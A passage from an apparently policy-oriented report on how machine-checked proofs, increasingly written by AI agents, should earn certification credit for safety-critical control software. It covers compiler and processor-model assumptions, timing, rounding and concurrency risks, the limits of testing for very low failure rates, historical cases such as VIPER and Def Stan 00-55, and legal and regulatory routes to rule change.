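| Sensor | The number it delivers is the pilot's current command, in whole degrees | Tests with the real sensor, connected and disconnected |
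| Control surface and aircraft | The surface moves to the commanded angle, and 25 degrees is safe | Rig tests and flight tests |

A fault at one of these links can cause an accident even though the theorem is true. If the operating system delivers a reading that is half a second old, the limiter returns the right angle for a command the pilot has already changed.

A larger proof can include more of the chain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the xv6 operating system and several programs running on it, so the theorem depends on assumptions about the hardware rather than the operating system. One such assumption is that a power failure never leaves a disk sector half written. Extending a proof moves its assumptions closer to the hardware, where a supplier can often test them more directly, but some always remain.

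### Three ways to get from source code to machine code

Compiled code can differ from what a programmer or a proof tool expects. Suppose a programmer wants to add 5 degrees to the command and first checks that the sum will not overflow:

```c
if (cmd + 5 < cmd) return 25;
```

The C standard does not define the result when cmd + 5 overflows, so an optimising compiler may assume that this never happens. Under that assumption, cmd + 5 is never less than cmd, so the compiler deletes the check. On most processors, a sum that is too large wraps around to a negative number, and a proof tool that models wrap-around would still confirm that the check works.

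The cheapest remedy is to prove properties of the source code and test the compiled program. A test would reveal the missing check if it used a very large command. For inputs the tests miss, the supplier relies on the compiler, and compiler defects can stay hidden for years. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tried four ways of using language models to find errors that rarely cause a visible failure. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that the team asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code really is safe, and it returned dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. Rust's rules forbid this, but the compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

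A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every program it translates. CompCert also defines overflow as wrapping around, so it would keep the check. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to a range of C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. They found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert, but about six processor-years of testing produced no wrong code from the verified part. However, the proof applies only to programs whose behaviour the language defines, and it usually doesn't cover the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into the final file.

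The third way is to prove the compiled program directly, as most of the 2026 projects did. The proof then doesn't rely on the compiler, assembler or linker. Leip adds that this approach works for any programming language and for handwritten machine code.

The seL4 team combined the second and third approaches. They proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification, then that the machine code from an ordinary compiler behaves exactly as the C code does. *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* reports both proofs and a third, that programs cannot change data without authorisation. The team did not have to verify the whole compiler, because the second proof covers only one of its outputs.

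| Method | What the supplier still trusts | After a change to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Test the compiled program | The compiler, for every input that the tests miss | Repeat the source-code proofs and the tests |
| Use a verified compiler | Descriptions of the language and processor, usually also the assembler and linker | Repeat the source-code proofs and recompile |
| Prove the compiled program | The processor description | Prove the new compiled program |

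For C control software that changes often, a verified compiler is probably the best choice, because one theorem covers every release and engineers can keep writing proofs about source code they understand. Direct proof suits small programs, hand-written machine code, and languages that have no verified compiler. Ebner argues that direct proof does not make compiler verification obsolete, since his engine is a compiler that generates code while running. His argument matters less for vehicles, whose control software seldom generates code while running.

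### Errors in the description of the machine

A verified compiler and a direct proof both depend on a description of the processor. *Islaris*, by Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, points out that earlier projects usually relied on descriptions that researchers had written by hand. It verifies machine code against authoritative descriptions instead. The xv6 and SafeJIT projects did the same for RISC-V, using RISC-V International's official model, which is written in a language called Sail.

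The xv6 proof also exposed an error in the official model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found another error, in the program that translates Sail into Lean. Ebner also describes an error in that translator, which left out a pair of brackets and so made every floating-point register in the Lean version eight bits wide. SafeJIT's theorem does not depend on the results of floating-point arithmetic, but a theorem about a control law would, so with this error it would not describe any real processor.

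Models also omit some processor behavior. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache, so a program that rewrites its own code may run the old version. The official RISC-V model does not cover this, and Ebner had to add a rule for it. The xv6 theorem assumes that one core's writes reach shared memory in the order the program made them. The RISC-V standard allows chips that reorder writes, so a supplier would have to confirm that its own chip does not.

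Other processors may have no official model. For x86-64, Ebner used an independent one based on Intel's manual and the behaviour of real chips. An assessor should ask where such a model came from and how it was tested against the hardware. A good test runs millions of instruction sequences on both and checks that the registers and memory agree afterwards. The assessor should also compare the model with the chip maker's published list of known defects.

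### What the 2026 proofs leave out

The published limits of the 2026 projects differ, and an assessor cannot infer them from the phrase "proved at the machine-code level".

| Project | Processor | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V | Inputs under 64 MB; no threads, dynamic linking or abnormal hardware behaviour |
| AlphaProof Code | AArch64, a 64-bit Arm design | A small program built on libsignal; no key generation; assumptions about the cryptography |
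| xv6 | RISC-V | No guarantee that the system makes progress or that processes cannot leak data to one another |
| SafeJIT | RISC-V and x86-64 | One thread; no interrupts or signals; no guarantee of correct results |
| Zellic and V12 | x86-64 | One thread; static linking; one specific processor; memory requests always succeed |

The Signal work covers a type of processor that phones use. EconoTimes reports that it includes two kinds of security proof. One relies on stated assumptions about how hard the cryptographic operations are to break, and the other, called symbolic, treats those operations as perfect. Neither would reveal a weakness in the operations themselves, so a railway supplier that proved its radio authentication this way would still need cryptographers to justify the assumptions.

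Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run the libraries it verified on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically, meaning the program loads shared code when it starts. Much flight and rail control software is statically linked and reserves all its memory in advance, so the restriction to static programs matters less there than on a desktop computer. The lack of interrupts matters more, because control software often relies on a timer interrupt to start each cycle.

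The Zellic and V12 proof shows how closely a result can depend on one processor. The standard C library on x86 chooses among several versions of its text-comparison routine according to the processor, so the same file can run different instructions on another computer. An aircraft maker that replaced an obsolete chip with a newer one could run code that the proof never covered, even if the software was unchanged. The theorem also allows the program to crash before it reaches its main function, which would be unacceptable in a flight computer that restarts in the air.

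### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined what goes wrong in proved software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several computers. People had proved all three long before AI could write such proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

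| Place | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code between the proved part and the operating system, network or disk | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the teams had proved. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, since such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. But users run the whole system, and some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. In Chapar, for example, the network could deliver the same message twice, which broke the consistency that the proof was supposed to guarantee. One of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's build program report success even though the prover had not finished.

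The researchers then built tests aimed at these weak places, and the tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A supplier could do the same for the angle limiter by testing the code that reads the sensor, converts the signal to degrees and passes on the result. Unknown gaps still turn up in recent projects, and the Ethereum Foundation describes several in the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a program correctly.

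Assuming less about the environment can expose such bugs during the proof. Ebner's model allows nearly every request to the operating system to fail, and lets the system place memory at any address below 2⁵⁶. His engine could only store addresses below 2⁴⁷ and did not always check that the addresses it received were that small, so the proof failed until the agents fixed the engine. If Ebner had assumed that addresses are always below 2⁴⁷, the proof would have succeeded and the bug would have remained. An assessor should be wary of assumptions that make the proof easier, such as that memory requests always succeed, unless the supplier can show why they hold in the equipment.

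### Timing, rounding, concurrency and hardware faults

Most proofs about control software concern the values a program computes, but a program can compute the right value and still cause a failure in at least four ways.

A program proved to give correct results may still give them too late. Suppose a processor runs at 200 million clock ticks a second and a control program must finish within 10 milliseconds, or 2 million ticks. The program runs 600,000 instructions at one tick each, and 20,000 of them read from memory. If the data are already in the processor's cache, the program finishes in 3 milliseconds. If every read takes 80 extra ticks because the data must come from main memory, the program needs 2.2 million ticks, or 11 milliseconds, and misses its deadline. The instructions and results are identical in both cases, so a proof that the results are correct does not show that the program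 will finish on time. Ordinary tests could also miss the slow case, because the data are usually in the cache. On a chip with several cores, programs on other cores can cause further delays by using the same memory. The supplier therefore needs a separate analysis of the longest possible running time, along with measurements on the real computer under heavy load.

Rounding errors may accumulate. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the system converted time. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer stored 0.1 as a binary number that was too small by about one ten-millionth. After the system had run continuously for 100 hours, the time was wrong by a third of a second, enough to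 make the radar search for the Scud in the wrong place. A one-hour test would have missed the error, because the time would have been wrong by only 0.003 seconds. A proof that treated 0.1 as exact would also have missed it, but a proof about the stored number could have caught it by showing how long the battery could run before the error became too large. The Patriot used fixed-point numbers, but binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.1 exactly either.

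Programs that run at the same time can interfere with each other. Suppose one program writes the pilot's command to memory 16 bits at a time while the limiter reads it. The command changes from −1, which is 32 ones in binary, to 0, which is 32 zeros. If the limiter reads the command when only the upper half has changed, it gets 16 zeros followed by 16 ones, which is 65,535. It then returns 25 degrees, although the pilot asked for almost nothing. The limiter's theorem still holds, because 25 is the right result for 65,535. Of the 2026 projects, xv6 handles such interference most thoroughly, because its theorem covers every order in which the cores can take their steps.

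The hardware may also malfunction. If a voltage disturbance makes the processor skip the instruction that replaces a large command with 25, the limiter returns a command of 40 unchanged. An ordinary proof assumes that the processor executes every instruction. *LAPSE* (2026) presents a framework in Rocq in which proofs must also cover executions where the processor skips instructions. The framework works on compiled code for 32-bit RISC-V processors. Skipped instructions are only one kind of fault, and radiation can also flip bits in memory. Vehicles mainly handle hardware faults with duplicate computers. Duplicates don't help against a false assumption in the proof, because computers running the same program would all make the same mistake.

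### What proofs and tests each find

Tests can easily miss rare errors that a proof would rule out. If a fault affects only one of the limiter's 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, a million random tests have about a one-in-4,300 chance of finding it. In one experiment, random testing missed five of the seven bugs that Anthropic had planted. Seven bugs are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and engineers who choose tests from the requirements should do better than random testing.

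Tests are better than proofs at finding differences between a formal description and the real system. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so programs behaved differently because of known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences because it did not cover CPython itself.

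A supplier with a good proof should therefore spend less on testing what the proof already shows and more on testing its assumptions. For the limiter, engineers could drop hundreds of tests that each try a different command. They would keep a few that send commands such as −40, 0 and 40 through the real sensor and electronics and measure the angle of the surface. They would also disconnect the sensor, load the processor heavily and interrupt the power.

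### Deciding which tests to keep

The table applies this reasoning to six common kinds of test, assuming that a machine-checked proof establishes the right functional properties and covers the compiled code by one of the three methods above. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulator of the vehicle. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs and faults. A standard may still require more testing. EN 50716 does so for components at SIL 3 and 4, and DO-333 always requires some tests on the target computer.

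| Test | Effect of a proof | Why | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Can replace most of it | The proof covers every input to the function | A few runs on the real processor to check its description |
| Integration | Can reduce it | Proofs can show that the software parts fit together, but not that devices and unproved code behave as assumed | Tests at every boundary between proved and unproved parts |
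| Hardware-in-the-loop | Leaves it largely untouched | These tests check the real electronics, which the proof only describes | Realistic scenarios, including start-up and restart |
| Timing | Leaves it untouched | A proof about results contains no running times | Analysis of the longest running time, and measurements under heavy load |
| Robustness | Can reduce it | The proof can cover every bad input value, but usually not broken hardware | Tests with disconnected sensors, power loss and corrupted memory |
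| Field trial | Leaves it untouched | The requirements may be wrong, and no model includes all weather, wear and human behaviour | The full trial |

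## Deciding whether the rules should change

A supplier with a sound proof and a sensible set of tests may still get less credit than the evidence deserves, or face an assessor who has to guess how much credit to give. A rule-maker who wants to deal with this has five main options, which the table applies to a proof of the angle limiter at the highest integrity level.

| Option | What would change for the supplier |
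|---|---|
| Leave the rules alone | Nothing |
| Clarify the rules for AI-written proofs | The same credit, with published guidance on what to submit |
| Give proofs more credit | Fewer tests or coverage measurements, for example no MC/DC where a proof covers every functional requirement |
| Require proofs | No approval without one |
| Replace lists of techniques with a safety argument | The supplier argues that the control surface will move safely, and decides what part the proof plays in the argument |

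No certification authority appears to have said publicly which option it prefers for AI-written proofs. CENELEC has come closest with its draft guidance on AI tools, which adds no requirements. Bernardi and colleagues quote a White House report that recommends formal methods and calls testing "necessary but insufficient", but that report covers cyber security, not certification. Most of the arguments therefore come from researchers and from earlier attempts at reform.

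### Leaving the rules alone

The case for leaving the rules alone is that they were never the main obstacle to using proofs. DO-333 gives credit for a proof whoever wrote it, and Airbus won approval for unit proof even under the older standard, which barely mentioned formal methods. If cost kept other companies from using proofs, cheaper proofs will bring them in, and authorities can settle open questions as real applications arrive. Rules written now for the AI tools of 2026 might also fit those of 2028 badly.

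Settling questions case by case suits a company like Airbus, which had its own specialists and years to persuade the authorities. It helps the next applicant much less, because an agreement between one company and one authority may never become public. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) lists commercial secrecy among the obstacles to learning which methods work. Leaving the rules unchanged would also keep component tests mandatory in rail and leave the car industry without set conditions for replacing tests.

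Uncertainty about the rules can discourage a company from offering a proof. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) describes a meeting at NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, before it ordered a new control system. Someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always demand such strong evidence in future. NATS went ahead, and the supplier delivered the system using formal methods. A less confident company might have withheld its proofs. A regulator could remove this worry by stating that a company that volunteers a proof on one project does not have to provide one on the next.

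### Clarifying the rules: the lesson of VIPER

Clear guidance would also tell suppliers how to describe what they have proved. In the 1980s, a British Ministry of Defence research establishment designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. It was deliberately simple and stopped whenever it detected an error. The designers described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, so that each level could be compared with the one above.

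Sales of the VIPER chip began before the proofs were finished. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) quotes literature that advertised a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". In 1988 a defence minister expected critical military equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament.

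The proofs covered much less than the advertising suggested. Cohn, who wrote them at the University of Cambridge, describes them in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. The proof relating the top two levels was complete, but it did not show whether the chip adds correctly. Both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof could be completed without analysing that expression. At the third level, Cohn worked out what each instruction does but did not finish comparing the results with the top level. Below that, the designers initially relied on a form of exhaustive simulation.

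NASA commissioned Brock and Hunt to review the work. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to claim a proof from the top-level specification down to the gates. They also found that the specification omitted important safety features, such as stopping when the memory fails to respond, and never established that the chip's addition operation gives the sum of two signed numbers. In a foreword to their report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, acknowledged that the proof was incomplete and that nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct.

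The ministry defended the chip in May 1991, telling Parliament that theoreticians were debating the meaning of "proved", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that VIPER was the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). It also disclosed that none of its own safety-critical systems used VIPER, and declined to say more because of legal proceedings. The ministry may have been right about the quality of the design, since the errors Cohn found were minor and were in the formal descriptions, not the chips. But a buyer who relied on the advertising would still have been misled. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the controversy a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

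A modern proof checker would settle part of such a dispute, because an axiom audit exposes an unfinished proof. But a buyer could not learn from the checker which levels the proof covers or what the specification leaves out. Guidance could therefore require a short statement with every proof, giving the theorem in plain words, the exact program and processor description it applies to, the behaviour it leaves out, and the tools it depends on. Keles notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish the limits of their proofs.

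One objection to guidance about AI is that it will become outdated quickly and that assessors may treat its suggestions as new requirements. The committee behind DO-178C had good reason to keep its objectives independent of technology. The rule-maker can avoid most of these problems by writing the guidance for any proof whose author the assessor has no reason to trust. This would cover AI agents, unknown contractors and future tools, and the assessor would not have to work out how much of a proof a machine wrote.

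### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Clarification leaves the amount of credit unchanged. Whether proofs deserve more depends partly on how much the tests they would replace can show.

Suppose a program fails at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is:

P(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−λ*t*)

The limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A program that fails at exactly that rate has a 37 per cent chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, and one that fails twice as often still has a 14 per cent chance. A billion failure-free hours is therefore only weak evidence that a program meets the limit. Testers would need about three billion failure-free hours to reduce the 37 per cent chance to 5 per cent. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, would take about 820 years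 to fly that many hours, and a change to the program could restart the count.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this at NASA and found none that would work for flight control:

- **Running many copies at once.** Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running, the expected wait for a single failure is still 114 years.
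- **Testing faster than real time.** This can work for a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is about 16 months. But a flight-control system may process ten inputs or more every second, which leaves little time to save.
- **Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement.** For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.
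- **Running several separately written versions.** The calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion in a paper submitted in 1990, and they still held it two decades later. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had become whether the simulator and the program that judges the results were correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The designers of a proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

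Statistical testing is still useful for less extreme targets. About 30,000 failure-free hours are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, and ten computers could complete them in about four months. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that the highest levels of reliability are hard to demonstrate this way.

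### Why a proof does not supply the number either

A proof would provide the missing figure, a failure rate of zero, only if the specification, the checker and the assumptions were all right, and an assessor can never be certain that they are. Littlewood and Strigini describe good development practice, including proving the absence of bugs, as evidence that a program may be perfect, not that it fails at some particular rate.

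Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that nothing is wrong with a proof or anything it depends on. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases the program might fail, and the proof is no guide to how often. If it failed once in 10,000 hours, the overall chance of failure in any hour would be 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. This is a thousand times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion. To meet that ceiling, the assessor would have to be 99.999 per cent confident in the proof.

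Nobody has the records to justify that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people did not collect evidence of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They were equally critical of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, because its users had never agreed on what following the recommended practices allowed anyone to claim about a system's reliability.

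The example does show why a proof and tests are worth more together than separately. Testing supports the figure of one failure in 10,000 hours, and confidence in the proof improves that figure a hundredfold. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems from the start so that engineers can both prove properties of them and test them statistically.

### Giving proofs more credit

No method can demonstrate the target failure rate, so rule-makers have no numerical reason to prefer tests to proofs. MC/DC is a good candidate for reform. Critics of DO-178B complained that it was extremely expensive and that studies had not confirmed its benefits.

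The effect of a reform would depend on the sector. In aviation, a supplier can already replace structural coverage under DO-333's four conditions, so the useful change would be to the rules for components verified by both proofs and tests. If a proof covers nine requirements and tests cover the tenth, the supplier could measure coverage only for the code that implements the tenth. In rail, CENELEC could let a supplier at SIL 3 or 4 drop most component tests if a proof covers every requirement of the component and the supplier still runs the component on the real processor. In cars, ISO could adopt conditions like DO-333's, which would give suppliers and assessors the same criteria.

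The main objection is that tests sometimes reveal faults nobody was looking for, including false assumptions in the proof. A test that engineers wrote only to satisfy MC/DC might expose an error in the description of the processor. But this is an expensive way to look for such errors, and some of the money saved could pay for the more direct tests of a proof's assumptions described earlier. The study of three proved distributed systems supports this division of effort, since none of the bugs it found was in the proved protocols. However, three systems are a small sample, and none controlled a vehicle.

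A rule-maker could grant the extra credit only if suppliers agree to report every proved property that later turns out to be false. Over time, these reports would provide the records that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, and the rule-maker could use them to raise or lower the credit.

### Requiring proofs: Defence Standard 00-55

Some rule-makers have gone further and made formal methods compulsory. In April 1989 the British Ministry of Defence told Parliament that consultation would settle how far its forthcoming standard for safety-critical software would make formal methods mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft of Defence Standard 00-55 followed in May. According to Jones and Thomas, it required developers to formally specify and verify all such software. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it.

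The UK Ministry of Defence issued *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* as an interim standard in 1991. It also applied to the tools used to develop, test, certify and maintain the software, if a hazard analysis showed that they were safety-critical. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes how British software engineers came to voice their hopes and fears in discussing the standard, mostly because of the role it gave to formal methods.

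The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew on whether helicopters can operate safely in current conditions. Its developers were the first to try to meet every requirement of the standard. The full 1997 version still required formal methods and included examples from SHOLIS, so the ministry evidently considered this requirement achievable.

*A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton) reports that the ministry nevertheless changed its approach in January 2005, when it released a new issue of a companion standard, 00-56. The new issue no longer prescribed particular processes. Suppliers instead had to justify their systems with explicit arguments and evidence, which gave them more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf products. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete that April, according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe,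 2014). A third issue of 00-55 eventually appeared and recommended civil standards such as DO-178.

Industry resistance and the growing use of off-the-shelf products both seem to have contributed to this reversal, though the published accounts do not show how much each mattered. Cheaper proofs weaken both reasons. Companies would have less cause to object to the cost, and a proof about compiled code can cover a product whose source code the buyer never sees. The buyer would still need a specification of what the product should do, and the seller may not have one.

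Supporters of a mandate can point out that good results alone have not created much demand for formal methods. The software company Praxis, which Thomas co-founded, built Tokeneer, an experimental security system, for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to show that formal methods were practical. The NSA found no faults in the software and rated the team's productivity the highest it had ever seen, but Jones and Thomas report that this led to no further NSA projects. They also write that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at SIL 4 in IEC 61508. Both have long advocated formal methods, and Praxis sold them, but their account also includes many failures.

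Sizewell B was one of the expensive cases. The British nuclear regulator required formal verification of the software that shuts the reactor down, which had about 100,000 lines of unique code and no formal specification. The work ran from 1989 to 1993, grew to more than 80 people and cost £7 million. A review attributed much of the cost to translating the specification documents into formal notation by hand. AI agents could now do much of that translation, but people would still have to check it against the original documents. A late proof would also still find design errors when they are expensive to fix.

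A broad mandate would also encourage weak specifications. A supplier who needs a proof only to get approval can choose a theorem that is true and easy to prove but has little to do with safety. A narrow mandate would be harder to evade. For example, a standard could require a proof that compiled code at the highest level never crashes or reads outside its own memory, with the authority supplying the theorem. The 2026 projects suggest that this is feasible for some programs, but none covered a complete flight or brake controller. Even a narrow mandate would be premature until several suppliers have produced such proofs for real equipment.

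Rule-makers can also require reasoning without prescribing its form. Jones and Thomas recall that a division of IBM once had a standard requiring programmers to indicate why each loop achieved its purpose. The standard gave an example of a suitable style but did not impose one. A similar rule today could require an argument for every loop at the highest integrity level, and a supplier could meet it with a machine-checked proof.

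### Replacing lists of techniques with a safety argument

The approach that replaced 00-55 could also apply to civil software. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended basing approval on explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

For the angle limiter, the supplier might claim that the control surface never moves beyond 25 degrees in flight. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

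| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software never commands more than 25 degrees | Machine-checked proof |
| The proved program is the one in the aircraft | Comparison of the bytes |
| The processor executes it as the proof assumes | Tests of the chip against its description |
| The surface moves to the commanded angle | Tests on a rig |
| 25 degrees is safe at every speed | Flight-control analysis and flight tests |

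The proof takes up one row, and an assessor can see what still needs other evidence. A list of techniques makes this harder, because a supplier can complete every entry without explaining how the results fit together. Littlewood and Strigini add that compliance-based schemes give companies little incentive to learn which methods work.

The difficulty is deciding when the evidence is enough. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* calls this one of the most subtle questions in constructing a safety argument. The ministry's experience suggests that suppliers struggled without more detailed instructions. Jolliffe writes that the expected software guidance under 00-56 "proved elusive", that the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and that the ministry decided to reissue it. Assessors with little experience of proofs would probably struggle even more if the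 rules left the form of the argument completely open.

Rule-makers could combine the two approaches by keeping the existing lists as the normal route and requiring an explicit argument only when a supplier wants a proof to replace a listed activity. Car makers already do roughly this under ISO 26262. An argument for each replacement would take much less effort than one for the whole system, and it would give assessors practice in judging such arguments.

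### What the law may already require

Legal duties can change with technology even if the standards stay the same. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers, including railway companies, to protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal said this means weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. A company may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In a prosecution, the company has to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

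Cheaper proofs can alter that balance. Suppose faults in a train's braking software would cause an expected £400,000 of harm over its life, and a proof would prevent £200,000 of it. If the proof costs £2.1 million, more than ten times the benefit, the company could probably justify doing without it. If AI cuts the cost by a factor of seven, as in the earlier lifetime example, the proof costs £300,000. A court might not consider that grossly disproportionate, since it is only one and a half times the benefit.

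Compliance with a standard is useful evidence, but it may not be enough. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The paper is about measuring reliability, but the same reasoning applies to an affordable proof that the standard does not require.

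Falling proof costs may affect liability less under European Union law. The new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict it. The cost of discovering the defect is irrelevant to this defence. Engineers could prove properties of software long before AI made it cheap, so a manufacturer could hardly have relied on the high price of proofs even before 2026.

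Cheap proofs could still affect the level of safety the public is entitled to expect, which is part of the directive's test for a defect. Failed attempts at a proof could also become evidence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and these might include a record of an AI agent failing to prove that the brakes always respond. A failed attempt does not show that the software is faulty, but a manufacturer who ignored it would have to explain why.

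Contracts can shift risk as well. Praxis offered free warranties on some projects with an agreed formal specification, because it could use the specification to distinguish an error from a customer's change of mind. On an air traffic information system for NATS, it agreed to repair any major fault free of charge for five years.

Courts mostly decide such questions after an accident, one case at a time. Suppliers need to know today which tests to run, and a judgment that may come in ten years is little help, so legal pressure can't replace clear rules. But it does give standards bodies a reason to review their rules before a court finds that following them was not enough.

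### Side effects of reform

Suppliers will concentrate on whatever earns credit with the least effort. It is much easier for AI agents to prove that a program never crashes than to prove that it meets its deadlines, so if a rule rewarded the number of proved properties, suppliers would produce many theorems about crashes and few about timing. Credit should therefore depend on which safety requirement a proof supports. An authority could also offer more help to suppliers who attempt the difficult properties, for example by reviewing their plans early.

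Assessors could receive more proofs than they can handle. If an office can review ten a year and suppliers submit 30 a year, 40 will be waiting after two years, which is four years' work. The proofs would also differ in form. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* points out that there are dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of things like the C language, computer memory and concurrency, so experience with one supplier's proof may be of limited use with the next. Galois, which sells verification services, wants the field to agree on shared foundations. An authority could help by publishing a short list of language and processor descriptions that it has already examined. Suppliers could use others but would have to expect a longer review.

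Reviewing a proof is also harder for an assessor than reviewing a failed test. Keles observes that a test that finds a bug produces a report a person can understand, whereas the definitions and models behind a proof are hard to check. Good explanations would help, but an authority that grants more credit for proofs will probably need to hire or train staff.

Reform could help or hurt smaller firms. AI gives them access to proof-writing skills that only specialists used to have, but a mandate would impose the same fixed cost on a company with one product as on a company with fifty. Praxis found that computer science graduates could begin to understand formal specifications after a day of mathematics and a four-day course, but learning to write good ones took longer and required experienced colleagues. Small suppliers could share the cost of proving common components, but *How Could Formal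 Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that no single organisation has much incentive to pay for a proof of widely used software when everyone benefits from it.

Keeping the rules as they are also carries a safety risk. If correcting a fault in a brake controller takes a day but retesting takes months, the manufacturer has a reason to postpone the correction until the next major release, and people drive with the known fault in the meantime. If the rules let the manufacturer rerun the proof and repeat only the affected tests, it could release the correction sooner.

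These side effects are a reason to start by clarifying the rules, which would make proofs easier for assessors to review without forcing any small firm to produce one. Proofs could then earn extra credit on a few projects where the potential saving is large and a proof can plausibly cover every requirement. Railway interlockings are the obvious place to begin.

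## Writing and trying out a rule change

Even a modest reform has to be written into a document that authorities recognise. This can take from a few months to most of a decade, depending on the document.

### Four routes to a new rule

The fastest way to try out a rule change is an agreement on a single project. The FAA records such an agreement in an issue paper, which contains the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the answer they reach. EASA uses a certification review item for the same purpose. Published figures for how long these documents take are hard to find, but the authority can't approve the product until they are finished.

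An industry can rely for years on agreements between a regulator and individual applicants. RTCA published DO-356A, a standard for aircraft cyber security, in June 2018. The FAA (2026) has accepted it for individual applicants through issue papers, but a June status report from the FAA (2026) still gives no date for general guidance.

The authority writes advisory material, such as the circular that recognises DO-178C, and consults the public on it. This material applies to every applicant. The FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), the first circular to recognise DO-178C, appeared 19 months after the standard. EASA took 14 months to get from its terms of reference to its decision, according to its *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). Other circulars have taken much longer. RTCA published a standard for rechargeable lithium batteries in December 2017, and the FAA expects to issue the matching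 circular at the end of 2026.

At a 2025 meeting on information security, the FAA said that an advisory circular must refer to a consensus standard and that a report is not enough, according to RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes* (2025). So a convincing research report on AI-written proofs would probably not lead directly to a circular.

The draft rail amendment on AI tools only adds explanations to an existing standard, yet CENELEC plans to take a year from consultation to publication, not counting the drafting. It asked for comments by 26 June 2026 and plans to publish the amendment in April 2027. National standards bodies would then have up to 12 months to adopt it.

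Writing a new edition of the standard is the slowest route. RTCA and EUROCAE approved the DO-178C committee in December 2004, RTCA published the standard in December 2011, and the FAA recognised it in July 2013. If they approved a new committee in December 2026 and each step took as long, RTCA would publish the new edition in December 2033 and the FAA would recognise it in July 2035.

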